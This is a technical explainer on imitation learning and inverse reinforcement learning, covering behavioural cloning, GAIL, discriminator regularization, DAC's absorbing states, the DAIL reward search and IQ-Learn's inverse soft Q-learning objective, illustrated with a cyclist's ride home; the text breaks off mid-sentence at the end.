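# IQ-Learn and adversarial imitation learning with few demonstrations: copying behaviour and inferring preferences

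## Imitation, inverse reinforcement learning and the observer's problem

Imitation learning trains a system to act using recordings of another agent's behaviour. The recordings contain the states the agent was in and the actions it took there, but not the reward, a number that measures how well each step served the agent's ends. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) uses the same recordings to infer a reward function under which the behaviour would make sense. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace IRL to work by Ng and Russell in 2000 and note that economists had been studying much the same problem since the 1980s under the name dynamic discrete choice.

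Adversarial imitation learning and related methods such as IQ-Learn produce both a policy that copies an agent's behaviour and a reward, sometimes from a single recording. But the reward can be a poor guide to the agent's preferences, even when the policy copies its behaviour very well.

Researchers call the recorded agent the expert, and one recorded run a demonstration or expert trajectory. The expert need not be skilled. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) allow the expert to follow any policy, not only an optimal one. When the aim is to infer the agent's preferences, "target agent" is the better term, and the person or system making the inference is the observer.

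### A ride home as a decision process

A woman cycles home from work every evening, and her ride can be modelled as a Markov decision process (MDP). The state is everything that affects what happens next, such as the junction she has reached, the weather and the colour of the lights. Her possible actions are turning left, turning right and going straight on. The dynamics give the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. The reward r(s,a) scores each action in each state, and might be low for hills and high for the path along the river. The MDP also includes a distribution over starting states and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, so the state must include anything earlier that still matters.

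A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state, such as a three-in-four chance of turning left at the bridge. The return is the sum of rewards along the ride, with the reward at step t multiplied by γ^t. With γ = 0.9, a hill ten junctions away counts about 35% as much as a hill here. Some papers drop the discount γ and fix a horizon H, the number of steps in a run.

One more quantity does a lot of work in this field. The occupancy measure records how often a policy visits each state-action pair, with later visits discounted:

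ρ_π(s,a) = (1 − γ) · π(a|s) · Σ_t γ^t · P(s_t = s | π)

Suppose the cyclist always reaches the bridge at t = 2, never returns to it that evening, and turns left there three times in four. The pair "bridge, left" then has occupancy 0.1 × 0.75 × 0.81, or about 0.06. The occupancies of all pairs add up to one, and the sum of each occupancy times its reward is the expected return times (1 − γ). So two policies with the same occupancy measure have the same expected return under every reward function on states and actions. An imitator that matches the cyclist's occupancy measure therefore does as well as she does under her own reward function, without having to infer whether she likes the river.

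### Behavioural cloning and how its errors compound

Behavioural cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, ignores the environment's dynamics. It treats each recorded state as an input and the expert's action as the correct label, then fits a policy by supervised learning, usually by maximizing the probability of the recorded actions. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes it as learning a direct mapping from states to actions without explicitly modelling the reward. The method is popular largely because it needs no simulator and no further contact with the expert.

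When the clone acts, its mistakes can lead it into situations the recordings don't cover. If the recordings show only the river route, one wrong turn puts the clone on a street where the cyclist never rode. It has no labels there, so a second wrong turn is more likely than the first. Robotics papers still discuss this problem. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes small policy errors that carry a robot into states the demonstrations hardly cover, where further errors follow. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, concludes that success in operation depends on whether the demonstrations cover the states that come up, so low error on the recordings does not guarantee it.

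If the clone picks the wrong action with probability ε at each step along the expert's path, and each step is worth at most 1, then by a classic bound its loss in return over H steps can reach the order of εH². A mistake can happen at any step, and in the worst case it forfeits the reward from all the steps that remain. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020), which credits the bound to Ross and Bagnell, explains the square as the inability to get back on track after a mistake. For a run of 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, the bound is 10 units of reward out of 100, compared with 0.1 if each mistake affected only the step where it happened.

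*IQ-Learn* (Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021) includes a toy example with three states and 100 steps. From the first state, the correct action leads with equal probability to either of the other two, but the single demonstration passes through only one of them. A behavioural clone learns nothing about the state the demonstration missed, and it averaged about 54 points out of 100. Two methods that take account of the dynamics scored 100 because they could infer which action leads from the missed state back to a state in the demonstration.

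Foster and colleagues show that cloning with the logarithmic loss can reduce the dependence of the clone's shortfall on the horizon H from quadratic, as in the textbook bound, to linear. Their result requires a deterministic expert, a policy class that contains the expert's policy, and a policy that applies the same rule at every time step, so that what it learns about a state applies whenever it reaches that state. If the rewards are scaled so that a whole run is worth a fixed amount, the bound no longer depends on H. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the shortfall did not grow with the length of the run. For an expert that randomizes, however, they find that the dependence is still quadratic in the worst case, and most IRL methods model the expert as randomizing.

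The worst case is far worse when actions are continuous, as steering angles are. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that the error in operation can exceed the error on the expert's data by a factor exponential in H, even in systems that damp small disturbances on their own. Their proof uses two possible worlds, each with an expert whose policy keeps that world stable but not the other. The learner has too few recordings to tell which world it is in. Doing nothing would be safe in both worlds but would copy the expert badly, and any smooth, deterministic policy that copies well destabilizes one of them. The bound applies to both IRL and cloning, provided the learner cannot act in the environment. It no longer holds if the expert's data are spread widely enough, and more elaborate policies, such as those that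 commit to several actions at a time, can avoid it. The systems in the proof were also built to be hard, which presumably explains why the bound is consistent with the walking robot result, where actions are continuous too.

A standard remedy is DAgger (short for dataset aggregation). The clone acts, the expert says what it would have done in the states the clone reached, and the clone is trained again with those answers added to the data. This requires access to the expert, so it isn't an option for an observer who has only a handful of old recordings.

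### The soft Q-function and maximum-entropy IRL

To get from actions to a reward, an observer needs an assumption about how the reward produces the actions. Perfect optimization is a bad one. A perfect optimizer would, barring ties, do the same thing every time it was in the same state, and one odd turn by the cyclist would then refute every reward on which that turn was not the best. The usual alternative adds a bonus for entropy, a measure of how random the policy is. The soft Q-function gives the value of taking action a in state s, counting the reward now and the discounted reward and entropy that follow:

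Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ · E_{s'} [ log Σ_{a'} exp Q(s',a') ]

The policy that maximizes reward plus entropy is then

π(a|s) = exp Q(s,a) / Σ_{a'} exp Q(s,a')

This is the Boltzmann policy, or softmax. If the river path has a soft Q-value of 2 and the main street has a value of 1, the cyclist takes the river path 73% of the time. Many papers multiply Q by a rationality parameter β. With the same two values, β = 3 raises the share to 95%, and β = 0 lowers it to 50%.

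Rawat and Rust point out that economists get the same softmax formula from a model in which the chooser does not act randomly. In that model, the cyclist always takes the action that is best for her, but part of her reward, such as a sore knee or an errand, is visible only to her. If those hidden parts follow a particular bell-like distribution (the Gumbel), her choices look random to an outsider and follow the softmax formula. An observer trying to infer her preferences therefore cannot tell from the formula whether a choice was a slip or had a private reason.

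Maximum-entropy IRL runs the model backwards. In the notation of Garg and colleagues, with ρ_E for the expert's occupancy measure, H(π) for the policy's discounted entropy and ψ for a penalty on the reward, the objective is

max_r min_π  E_{ρ_E}[r(s,a)] − E_{ρ_π}[r(s,a)] − H(π) − ψ(r)

The objective is to find the reward under which the expert's behaviour compares best with that of its strongest rival, where the rival is scored on both reward and randomness. The inner step finds this rival, which is the Boltzmann policy for the current reward, and the outer step changes the reward in the expert's favour. Many rewards fit the same behaviour, so the penalty ψ, the reward regularizer, is needed to pick one.

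An older form of the idea describes each ride by a few features (minutes, climbs, stretches along the river) and averages them over the recordings. It then chooses the most random policy that reproduces those averages. The solution is again a Boltzmann policy, for a reward that is a weighted sum of the features. The algorithm finds the weights through simple corrections. If the model's rides contain two climbs on average and the cyclist's contain one, it lowers the weight on climbs, solves the decision problem again and compares again. Ziebart and colleagues applied this to taxi drivers in Pittsburgh and, by Rawat and Rust's account, correctly predicted nearly 80% of the routes held back for testing. The classic algorithm requires known dynamics and must solve the whole problem again at every correction, which limits it to small environments with countable states.

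### Acting alike and knowing what someone wants

An imitator has to do as well as the expert in the environment where the expert was recorded. The usual measure is the imitation gap, the expert's expected return minus the imitator's, both under the true reward. A method can achieve an imitation gap of zero and still fail at the observer's task, which is to say what the target would want if circumstances changed.

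A cyclist takes the river path every evening. She may like the water, want to avoid the hill, or feel unsafe in traffic. An imitator can't distinguish these explanations, because all three predict the same route. Then the city opens a protected cycle lane on the main street. She may switch if she was avoiding traffic, but will stay on the river path if she likes the water. An imitator trained on the earlier recordings will choose the river path either way.

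Rawat and Rust describe a national example. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars and has hardly varied it, so a model that only summarizes past purchases is of little use for predicting the effects of a lower tax. Gillingham and colleagues instead inferred Danish car owners' preferences and used them to simulate other tax rates. They predicted that combining a lower tax on new cars with a higher tax on petrol would leave most citizens better off, raise total revenue from cars and cut carbon dioxide emissions. A summary of behaviour could not support the claim that citizens would be better off, because that claim is about their preferences.

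An inferred reward is not always better than a copy. Rawat and Rust also describe a self-driving car with a reward learned from city traffic. If the method has confused what drivers want with how city traffic happens to move, the car may do well in town and fail on country roads, just as a clone would. They warn that sparse data can make inferred rewards noisy and unreliable. Imperfect demonstrations cause problems for both approaches. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) notes that even perfect imitation of a flawed demonstration reproduces the flaws. If a cyclist misses her turning by mistake, a clone will miss it too, and an observer inferring her preferences may conclude that she prefers the longer route.

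### What "few demonstrations" can mean

Papers in this field report results from one demonstration, or ten, but these numbers can't be compared without knowing what was counted as a demonstration. The experiments in *IQ-Learn* alone use several counting conventions. In the table, "offline" means the learner trains only on the recordings, and "online" means it may also act in the environment while it trains.

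| Experiments by Garg and colleagues | Demonstrations | Steps kept | Expert's actions visible | Learner's access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot and CartPole (simple control) | 1 to 15 | every 20th | yes | offline |
| LunarLander (landing a craft) | 1 to 15 | every 5th | yes | offline |
| MuJoCo (simulated walking bodies) | 1 or 10 | all | yes | online |
| Atari games | 20 | all | yes | online |
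| CartPole, LunarLander and Hopper, from states only | 1 or 10 | all | no | online |

The amount of data in a demonstration depends first on its length. In *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2022) set out to explain why adversarial methods succeed with one trajectory on walking tasks with a horizon of 1,000 steps. That trajectory contains a thousand state-action pairs. Keeping only every 20th step leaves fifty pairs, yet a paper that uses them will still report one demonstration.

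A thousand steps from one run, however, give less information than a thousand separate observations, because each step depends on the one before. Foster and colleagues show that for this reason the standard guarantee for cloning improves with the number of trajectories and not with their length. Variety also matters, and *Physical AI* distinguishes demonstrations in many environments from repeats under the same conditions. An observer may learn less about the cyclist from thirty rides along the river path on dry evenings than from three rides on which a road was closed.

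The learner may also be unable to see the expert's actions. A video of the ride shows her positions but may not show how she used the handlebars and brakes. When Garg and colleagues withheld the expert's actions, the learner could no longer reach the expert's level from one demonstration in their three test environments, but it could from ten.

The largest difference is usually in the last column of the table. (Foster and colleagues use "online" in another sense, for a learner that can also query the expert.) A learner that can act in a simulator may need few demonstrations because it gathers the rest of its data itself. On the Atari games, IQ-Learn had 20 demonstrations and took around 300,000 steps of its own play to converge. Those steps teach it how the game responds to its actions, but they contain no further choices by the expert. At the other extreme, a model of route preferences for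 Google Maps used 110 million recorded trips. It is the largest published application of IRL that Rawat and Rust know of.

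## Adversarial imitation: a discriminator and a policy

The classic algorithm for maximum-entropy IRL solves a whole decision problem every time it corrects the reward. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, avoided this by improving the reward and the policy together, a small step at a time. Their method, GAIL, borrows its design from generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network produces images while another learns to tell them from real ones. In GAIL, the policy takes the place of the image-maker. The second network, the discriminator, takes a state-action pair and outputs D(s,a), an estimate of the probability that the pair came from the expert. (Ho and Ermon's own formulas use the opposite labels, with D close to 1 for the policy's pairs.)

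### One round of training

Training starts with an untrained policy and a fixed set of demonstrations. In each round, the policy first acts in the environment to produce new runs, called rollouts. To copy the cyclist, it would make several simulated rides home. The discriminator then trains on pairs from her rides and the simulated ones. Each update adjusts its weights slightly to raise D on her pairs and lower it on the policy's.

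The discriminator's output then becomes a reward for each pair in the rollouts:

r(s,a) = −log(1 − D(s,a))

A pair with D = 0.9 gets a reward of 2.3, and a pair with D = 0.1 gets 0.1. The last step is ordinary reinforcement learning, which makes the actions that led to a higher total reward more probable. Ho and Ermon limit how much the policy can change in one update, because estimates from a few rollouts are noisy. The next round begins with new rollouts from the updated policy.

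The policy learns from the sum of future rewards, so if a turn leads to streets the cyclist never uses, the lower rewards later in the ride count against that turn. With this signal, which behavioural cloning lacks, GAIL can learn to get back to her route after a mistake, even if no demonstration shows how.

### What the discriminator estimates

With λ for the weight on the policy's entropy, the whole procedure looks for a solution of

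min_π max_D  E_{ρ_E}[log D(s,a)] + E_{ρ_π}[log(1 − D(s,a))] − λH(π)

For a fixed policy, the best discriminator can treat each pair separately. It chooses D to maximize ρ_E log D + ρ_π log(1 − D), whose derivative is zero when ρ_E/D = ρ_π/(1 − D). This gives

D*(s,a) = ρ_E(s,a) / (ρ_E(s,a) + ρ_π(s,a))

The pair "bridge, left" had an occupancy of about 0.06 on the cyclist's rides. If the policy's occupancy there is 0.02, D* is 0.75 and the reward is 1.39. If the policy's occupancy is 0.18, D* is 0.25 and the reward is 0.29. Her habits are the same in both cases, so the difference in reward comes entirely from the policy.

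### How the regularizer fixes the distance

GAIL's objective is a special case of the maximum-entropy objective, with one particular reward regularizer ψ. Ho and Ermon prove that the maximum over rewards and the minimum over policies can swap places. For any fixed policy, the most that the choice of reward can achieve is then

d_ψ(ρ_E, ρ_π) = max_r  Σ (ρ_E(s,a) − ρ_π(s,a)) · r(s,a) − ψ(r)

This number measures how far apart the two occupancy measures are, and the policy is trained to make it small while staying random. The choice of ψ determines how this difference is measured.

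If ψ is constant, rewards can be arbitrarily large, so even a tiny mismatch on a single state-action pair makes the distance infinite, and the policy must match the expert exactly. Suppose instead that ψ is zero for weighted sums of a few features, with a weight vector of length at most one, and infinite for every other reward. The distance is then the Euclidean distance between the expert's feature averages and the policy's. This version works in large environments, but a policy can match the cyclist's average minutes and climbs and still ride differently.

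GAIL's regularizer allows any positive reward and adapts to the expert's data:

ψ(r) = E_{ρ_E}[ r − log(1 − e^(−r)) ]

Substituting r = −log(1 − D) into the distance turns it into the discriminator's objective. Inserting D* then gives, apart from a constant,

KL(ρ_E ‖ m) + KL(ρ_π ‖ m),  where m = (ρ_E + ρ_π)/2

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log-ratio of two distributions. The sum is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which some authors define as half this value. The sum is zero only when the two occupancy measures agree, and it can't exceed 2 log 2, about 1.39.

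### When the expert's occupancy is a handful of points

This assumes that ρ_E is known. In practice, the learner has only the frequencies of state-action pairs in the demonstrations, and Ho and Ermon point out that most of these are exactly zero in a large environment. Matching them exactly would prevent the policy from visiting any pair missing from the demonstrations.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence doesn't remove the problem if the discriminator is flexible enough. Suppose the demonstration is one ride thinned to fifty pairs, each with a position to the nearest centimetre and a steering angle. A simulated ride will almost never reproduce any of these pairs exactly, so the discriminator can memorize them and output 1 on them and 0 on everything else. The divergence then stays at its maximum whatever the policy does. A ride ten centimetres from the cyclist's line and a ride in a different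 town both earn zero reward, so the policy has no direction in which to improve.

Real networks come close to this quickly. In *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the discriminator could easily separate the two kinds of data within a few updates. Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis (2020), in *Lipschitzness Is All You Need To Tame Off-policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, review the remedies, which either weaken the discriminator or make its task harder. Researchers have used smaller networks, added noise to the labels and enlarged the expert's data with altered copies. Blondé and colleagues found the best trade-off with a gradient penalty, an extra term in the discriminator's loss:

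penalty = c · E[ (‖∇D(s,a)‖ − k)² ]

Here ‖∇D‖ is how steeply the output changes with the state or action, k is a target steepness (often 1), and c sets the penalty's strength. Some implementations apply the penalty to the raw output, before it is mapped to a value between 0 and 1. To memorize fifty points, the discriminator needs its output to drop sharply around each one, and the penalty discourages sharp drops. If the raw output is 3 at a recorded point and can change by at most 1 per metre, it can't fall below 2 a metre away. Rides near her line can then earn more reward than rides farther off, so the policy can improve by small steps. But this assumes that nearby states deserve similar rewards, which can be wrong where the river path is only half a metre from the river.

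Blondé and colleagues found that their agents could not learn without a limit on the reward's steepness. They also show how, without one, small differences between states can grow over a run into enormous differences in estimated value. They call the limit indispensable, but that is too strong as a general claim. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, got excellent results on the same four walking tasks with no explicit discriminator regularizer.

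Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Benefits of Regularization*, analyse a penalty on the squared reward, weighted by how often the expert and the policy visit each pair. This limits the size of the reward rather than its steepness. They prove that the penalty, combined with a regularized policy, allows faster learning from finite data under their regularized objective, but they note that it need not make the reward smooth. In the example of the fifty memorized points, if the penalty has equal weights and a suitable strength, the best unrestricted reward is 1 on each recorded pair and −1 on each pair the policy visits. These rewards are bounded, but the near miss and the ride in the wrong town still score the same.

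An overconfident discriminator can also do harm by rewarding too much, because −log(1 − D) grows without limit as D approaches 1. According to the survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), poor behaviour sometimes scores near 1 early in training, and the sudden spike in reward destabilizes the policy. One fix is to clip the outliers. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which applies adversarial imitation to language-model reasoning, also addresses a discriminator that lags behind the policy, leaving errors for the policy to exploit. It combines several discriminator updates per policy step, a store of earlier examples and clipped rewards.

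### Reusing old rollouts

GAIL needs little expert data but many simulator steps. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) reports that on most simulated walking tasks, GAIL needs as few as 200 expert steps, from four trajectories, but as many as 25 million steps taken by the policy. Much of this inefficiency comes from discarding the rollouts after each round.

DAC keeps the rollouts in a replay buffer and trains both the discriminator and the policy on samples from it. Instead of storing a fixed reward for each step, the algorithm computes the reward with the latest discriminator every time it samples that step.

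The buffer changes what the discriminator estimates, because the negative examples now come from a mixture of all the policies so far instead of only the current one. Weighting each stored pair by the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability in the buffer would correct for this, but those probabilities are hard to estimate and the weights can add a lot of noise. Kostrikov and colleagues left the weights out and found that the method still worked well. Across their tasks, DAC needed about a tenth as many steps in the environment on average.

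### Rewards that favour long or short episodes

DAC also addresses a bias that comes mainly from the reward function rather than the demonstrations. Many tasks end early, such as when a walking robot falls over or a cyclist reaches home, and GAIL implicitly gives zero reward for everything after the end. Since the reward −log(1 − D) is never negative, continuing is worth at least as much as stopping. Another common reward, log D, is always negative and so favours ending the episode as soon as possible.

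Kostrikov and colleagues illustrate the first case with two ordinary states and a goal. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. A rival policy goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and then to the goal. The step from 1 to 2 makes up half of the steps in both runs, so its D* is 1/2 and its reward is 0.69. The step to the goal makes up half of the expert's steps but a quarter of the rival's, so its D* is 2/3 and its reward is 1.10. The backward step never occurs in the demonstration, so its reward is 0. With γ = 0.99, the expert's route has a return of 1.78 and the loop has a return of 2.44. The expert's route would have the higher return only if γ were below about 0.73. In the same way, an imitator of the cyclist could get a higher return by circling the last few streets than by going home.

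The bias can also make a method look better than it is. Kostrikov and colleagues fixed the discriminator's output at 0.5 for every pair, so it contained no information about the expert, and trained a policy for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. With this constant reward, the policy learned to keep the robot upright. It reached about a third of the expert's return and beat behavioural cloning without using any demonstrations. A high score on a task like this is therefore weak evidence that the discriminator has learned anything about the expert.

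DAC addresses this by letting every finished run continue in an absorbing state, which the agent can never leave. A flag marks the state, and the discriminator learns a reward for it from both the expert's runs and the policy's. If the expert finishes quickly, being in the absorbing state looks expert-like and earns reward, so the policy loses reward by delaying. On a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block quickly, GAIL's reward without absorbing states failed completely with 600 human demonstrations, while DAC soon learned the task. Orsini and colleagues later confirmed that positive rewards lose their advantage on tasks of variable length once absorbing states are in place.

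### A search for better reward functions

A learner can use rewards other than −log(1 − D). Any increasing function of D would reward expert-like behaviour, and a few functions that aren't increasing have also been tried. Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, searched for a better reward function by experiment. They wrote the candidates in terms of the log-ratio ℓ = log(ρ_E/ρ_π), which an ideal discriminator computes before squeezing its output between 0 and 1.

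The search began with four functions from earlier work. In each of ten generations, the language model GPT-4.1-mini received twenty pairs of functions with their scores and wrote a new function from each pair. Chirra and colleagues trained policies with every candidate on a simplified version of the game Space Invaders, then measured how far the resulting behaviour was from the expert's. The ten best functions went on to the next generation. After 200 candidates and three hours, the winner was

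r = 0.5 · sigmoid(ℓ) · (tanh(ℓ) + 1)

Since sigmoid(ℓ) is D, this is the same as D³ / (D² + (1 − D)²). The table compares this function, named DAIL, with the four functions it started from. AIRL is designed to recover a reward that still works when the dynamics change, and FAIRL is a variant that swaps the two distributions in AIRL's divergence.

| Reward function | Formula | Distance minimized | Sign | Value at ℓ = −2 | Value at ℓ = 0 |
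|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | log(1 + e^ℓ) | Jensen–Shannon | positive | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| log D | −log(1 + e^(−ℓ)) | one without a common name | negative | −2.13 | −0.69 |
| AIRL | ℓ | KL(ρ_π ‖ ρ_E) | either | −2 | 0 |
| FAIRL | −ℓe^ℓ | KL(ρ_E ‖ ρ_π) | either | 0.27 | 0 |
| DAIL | 0.5 · sigmoid(ℓ) · (tanh(ℓ) + 1) | none | positive | 0.002 | 0.25 |

On the game used for the search, DAIL's behaviour was 20% closer to the expert's than GAIL's was, and its return was 12.5% higher. DAIL also did better on two games not used in the search. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 1, it scored 1.01 on Breakout against GAIL's 0.85, and 0.66 on Asterix against 0.52. On five simulated robot tasks, DAIL had the best average, although AIRL had a slightly higher median and beat it on Reacher, where an arm must touch a target.

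Chirra and colleagues attribute the gain to how little DAIL rewards poor behaviour. Most pairs the policy visited during training had a log-ratio between −1 and 0, with a tail near −2 that they associate with random behaviour. At −2, GAIL's reward is still 18% of its reward for a perfect match, whereas DAIL's is less than 1%. Their test of the formula's parts supports this explanation. The full formula did best, followed by the tanh part and then the sigmoid alone, which rewards poor behaviour the most.

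DAIL's advantage over GAIL depends on how the discriminator is regularized. Averaged over the three games, DAIL scored higher under three of five ways of regularizing it, including the gradient penalty (0.85 against 0.73), but lower with no regularization (0.80 against 0.85). GAIL therefore did better on these games without a gradient penalty than with one, which is further evidence that the penalty isn't indispensable. Episodes in the games varied in length, and Chirra and colleagues think the AIRL and log D rewards did badly there because negative rewards led the policy to end the game early. Part of DAIL's lead over those two may therefore come from a survival bonus, though GAIL has one too. DAIL also corresponds to no known divergence of this family, so it lacks the theoretical guarantees that come with one.

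### What remains when the copy is perfect

If the policy matches the expert's occupancy measure exactly, D* is 1/2 on every pair that either of them visits, and the reward is the same everywhere, as in the table's last column. Under GAIL's formula, the river path and each red light where the cyclist waits all earn 0.69. Chirra and colleagues note that training settles at this point if the discriminator reaches its optimum in every round. In episodes of fixed length, all policies score equally under a constant reward, so an observer can't learn from it whether the cyclist likes the water.

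The output measures what the policy does too rarely or too often compared with her, as the bridge example showed. Stopping earlier doesn't make it a measure of her preferences.

In practice, the reward can still vary somewhat. If λ is above zero, a constant reward would leave only the entropy bonus to influence the policy, which would drift towards random actions. Training therefore settles with D just far enough from 1/2 to keep the policy near the expert's behaviour, and those small differences carry some information about her choices. But Ho and Ermon set λ to zero on every task except Reacher, where they also tried small positive values. In DAC, the buffer still contains earlier policies' mistakes when the current policy is perfect, so the discriminator's output continues to vary, partly according to which mistakes those policies made.

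For a street that neither the cyclist nor the policy has used, such as the main street with its new cycle lane, the formula for D* is zero divided by zero. A trained network still outputs a number there, but it comes from extrapolation.

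## IQ-Learn: one Q-function for reward and policy

GAIL trains two networks, and each one's target moves whenever the other changes. Garg and colleagues showed that one network can replace both, because a soft Q-function determines both a policy and a reward. The policy is the softmax of Q, and the reward is Q minus the value of everything that comes later. Their method, IQ-Learn (short for inverse soft Q-learning), starts from the same maximum-entropy objective as GAIL and rewrites it so that Q is the only unknown.

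### From a Q-function back to a reward

Reinforcement learning normally starts with a reward and works out Q. To go the other way, IQ-Learn needs the soft value of a state, which is the average of Q over the policy's actions plus the policy's entropy in that state:

V^π(s) = E_{a∼π} [ Q(s,a) − log π(a|s) ]

The inverse soft Bellman operator then subtracts the discounted value of the next state from Q:

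r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ · E_{s'} [ V^π(s') ]

Suppose the cyclist at the bridge chooses between the river path, with a Q-value of 2, and the main street, with a Q-value of 1, as before. Under the softmax policy, the soft value of the bridge is 2.31. If turning towards the bridge at the previous junction has a Q-value of 2.5 and γ is 0.9, the reward for that turn is 2.5 − 0.9 × 2.31, or about 0.42. The remaining 2.08 is the discounted soft value of the bridge.

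For a fixed policy, Q-functions and rewards correspond one to one. When the reward is known, the formula becomes a set of linear equations for Q, one for each state-action pair, which has a single solution because γ is below 1. An algorithm can therefore search over Q-functions instead of rewards without gaining or losing any candidates. The correspondence depends on the dynamics, so the same Q-function would imply a different reward in a town where the turn led somewhere else.

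### Solving for the policy

Once Q replaces the reward in the maximum-entropy objective, the rival policy's part becomes very simple. At step t, its reward plus entropy averages V(s_t) − γV(s_{t+1}), and the sum over a discounted ride is

V(s_0) − γV(s_1) + γV(s_1) − γ²V(s_2) + …

Every term cancels except the first, so the rival's score is (1 − γ) times the expected value of the starting state. The factor 1 − γ comes from the occupancy measure.

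Garg and colleagues then limit the reward regularizer to averages over the expert's data, ψ(r) = E_{ρ_E}[r − φ(r)], where φ is a concave function. The objective is now

J(π,Q) = E_{ρ_E} [ φ( Q(s,a) − γ E_{s'} V^π(s') ) ] − (1 − γ) E_{s_0} [ V^π(s_0) ]

The aim is to find the Q-function that makes J largest against the policy that makes it smallest. In GAIL, finding that policy takes reinforcement learning. Here it takes one line of algebra, because the soft value can also be written as

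V^π(s) = log Σ_a exp Q(s,a) − KL( π(·|s) ‖ softmax of Q(s,·) )

The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when π is the softmax of Q. So for a given Q, the softmax policy gives every state its highest possible soft value. At the bridge, it gives 2.31, compared with 2.19 for choosing at random and 2 for always taking the river path. A higher soft value lowers the second term of J. It also lowers the implied reward inside φ, which lowers the first term as long as φ is increasing. The softmax policy therefore minimizes J for that Q.

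Writing V*(s) for log Σ_a exp Q(s,a), the problem becomes

max_Q  E_{ρ_E} [ φ( Q(s,a) − γ E_{s'} V*(s') ) ] − (1 − γ) E_{s_0} [ V*(s_0) ]

This problem is concave in Q, so an optimizer cannot get stuck at a local maximum that isn't global. The log-sum-exp function V* is convex, so the terms that subtract it are concave, and applying an increasing concave φ keeps them concave.

The result has two limits. First, the usual choice of φ rises only up to a certain reward and then falls. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that J is less well behaved beyond that point, but they prove that the solution lies on the rising side and that no other saddle point exists. Second, the problem is concave in the values of Q, not in the weights of a neural network that outputs them, so the optimizer is not guaranteed to find the best solution when Q is a network.

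### Why the method counts as non-adversarial

With discrete actions, IQ-Learn has no policy network. Each update to Q immediately changes the softmax policy, so the policy is always the best one for the current reward. IQ-Learn is called "non-adversarial" because it optimizes this way. Its solution is still the saddle point of the original min-max problem over reward and policy, and an adversarial method with the same regularizer would reach the same policy if both methods were optimized perfectly.

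With continuous actions such as steering angles, the sum inside V* becomes an integral that is usually too hard to compute, so Garg and colleagues train a separate policy network to approximate the softmax. They use the policy update from soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Training alternates between updating Q to raise J with the policy fixed, and updating the policy to raise the average of Q(s,a) − log π(a|s) with Q fixed.

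This looks much like GAIL's alternation, and where φ is increasing, the policy update does lower J, as an adversarial update would. The argument for calling it non-adversarial is that the SAC update always pushes the policy toward the softmax. An adversarial policy would instead follow the slope of J downward, which can lead away from the softmax when the implied rewards are past the peak of φ. On this basis, Garg and colleagues claim that their version converges given enough steps, and that ValueDICE, an earlier method that also learns a Q-function but updates its policy adversarially, may not.

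*Inverse Q-Learning Done Right* (2025) nevertheless lists IQ-Learn among algorithms with a primal-dual structure, in which one set of variables maximizes an objective while another minimizes it. This description seems fair for the actor-critic version. The label "non-adversarial" fits the discrete version better, because it solves for one of the two sets exactly.

### The χ² objective and the training loop

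In most of their experiments, Garg and colleagues use φ(x) = x − x²/(4α), which penalizes the squared reward on the expert's data. The objective is then

max_Q  E_{ρ_E}[r_Q] − (1/4α) · E_{ρ_E}[r_Q²] − (1 − γ) E_{s_0}[V*(s_0)],  where r_Q = Q(s,a) − γ E_{s'} V*(s')

A larger α means a weaker penalty. For a fixed policy, the best reward is 2α(1 − ρ_π/ρ_E). With this reward, the distance between the two occupancy measures is proportional to the χ²-divergence, the average squared relative difference between them. For example, the pair "bridge, left" has an occupancy of 0.06 on the cyclist's rides. With α = 1, its reward is 1.33 if the policy's occupancy there is 0.02 and −4 if it is 0.18, compared with 1.39 and 0.29 under GAIL. This reward therefore penalises excess visits much more heavily than GAIL's does, and it has no lower limit on pairs that the expert rarely visits.

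A hard limit on the size of the reward would instead give the total variation distance, and a limit on its steepness would give the Wasserstein distance. On LunarLander with one demonstration, the χ², Jensen–Shannon and Hellinger divergences performed about equally well, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence did worse.

The training loop has these steps:

1. Draw a batch of recorded steps (s, a, s') from the demonstrations. If the learner can act in the environment, draw another batch from a buffer of its own steps.
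2. Compute V(s) and V(s') from Q. With continuous actions, estimate them using actions sampled from the policy network.
3. For the expert's steps, compute the implied reward Q(s,a) − γV(s'), apply φ and take the average.
4. Subtract an estimate of (1 − γ)V(s_0), and adjust the weights of Q to increase the result.
5. With continuous actions, also move the policy network towards the softmax of Q.
6. If the learner can act, let it take more steps and add them to the buffer.

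Garg and colleagues needed fewer than 15 lines of code to add this to existing implementations of soft Q-learning and SAC. They compared a tabular version with classic maximum-entropy IRL on a small grid. The two methods produced very similar rewards, and IQ-Learn was more than three times as fast because it skipped one of the classic algorithm's two passes through the problem.

Step 3 is approximate when the environment is random. The objective averages V over all possible next states before applying φ, but a recorded step contains only one of them. Squaring the reward from that single next state adds the variance of γV(s') to the penalty, so an action with an uncertain outcome gets a larger penalty than one with a certain outcome and the same average reward. If each action has only one possible outcome, the two calculations give the same result.

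After training, the reward for a step is

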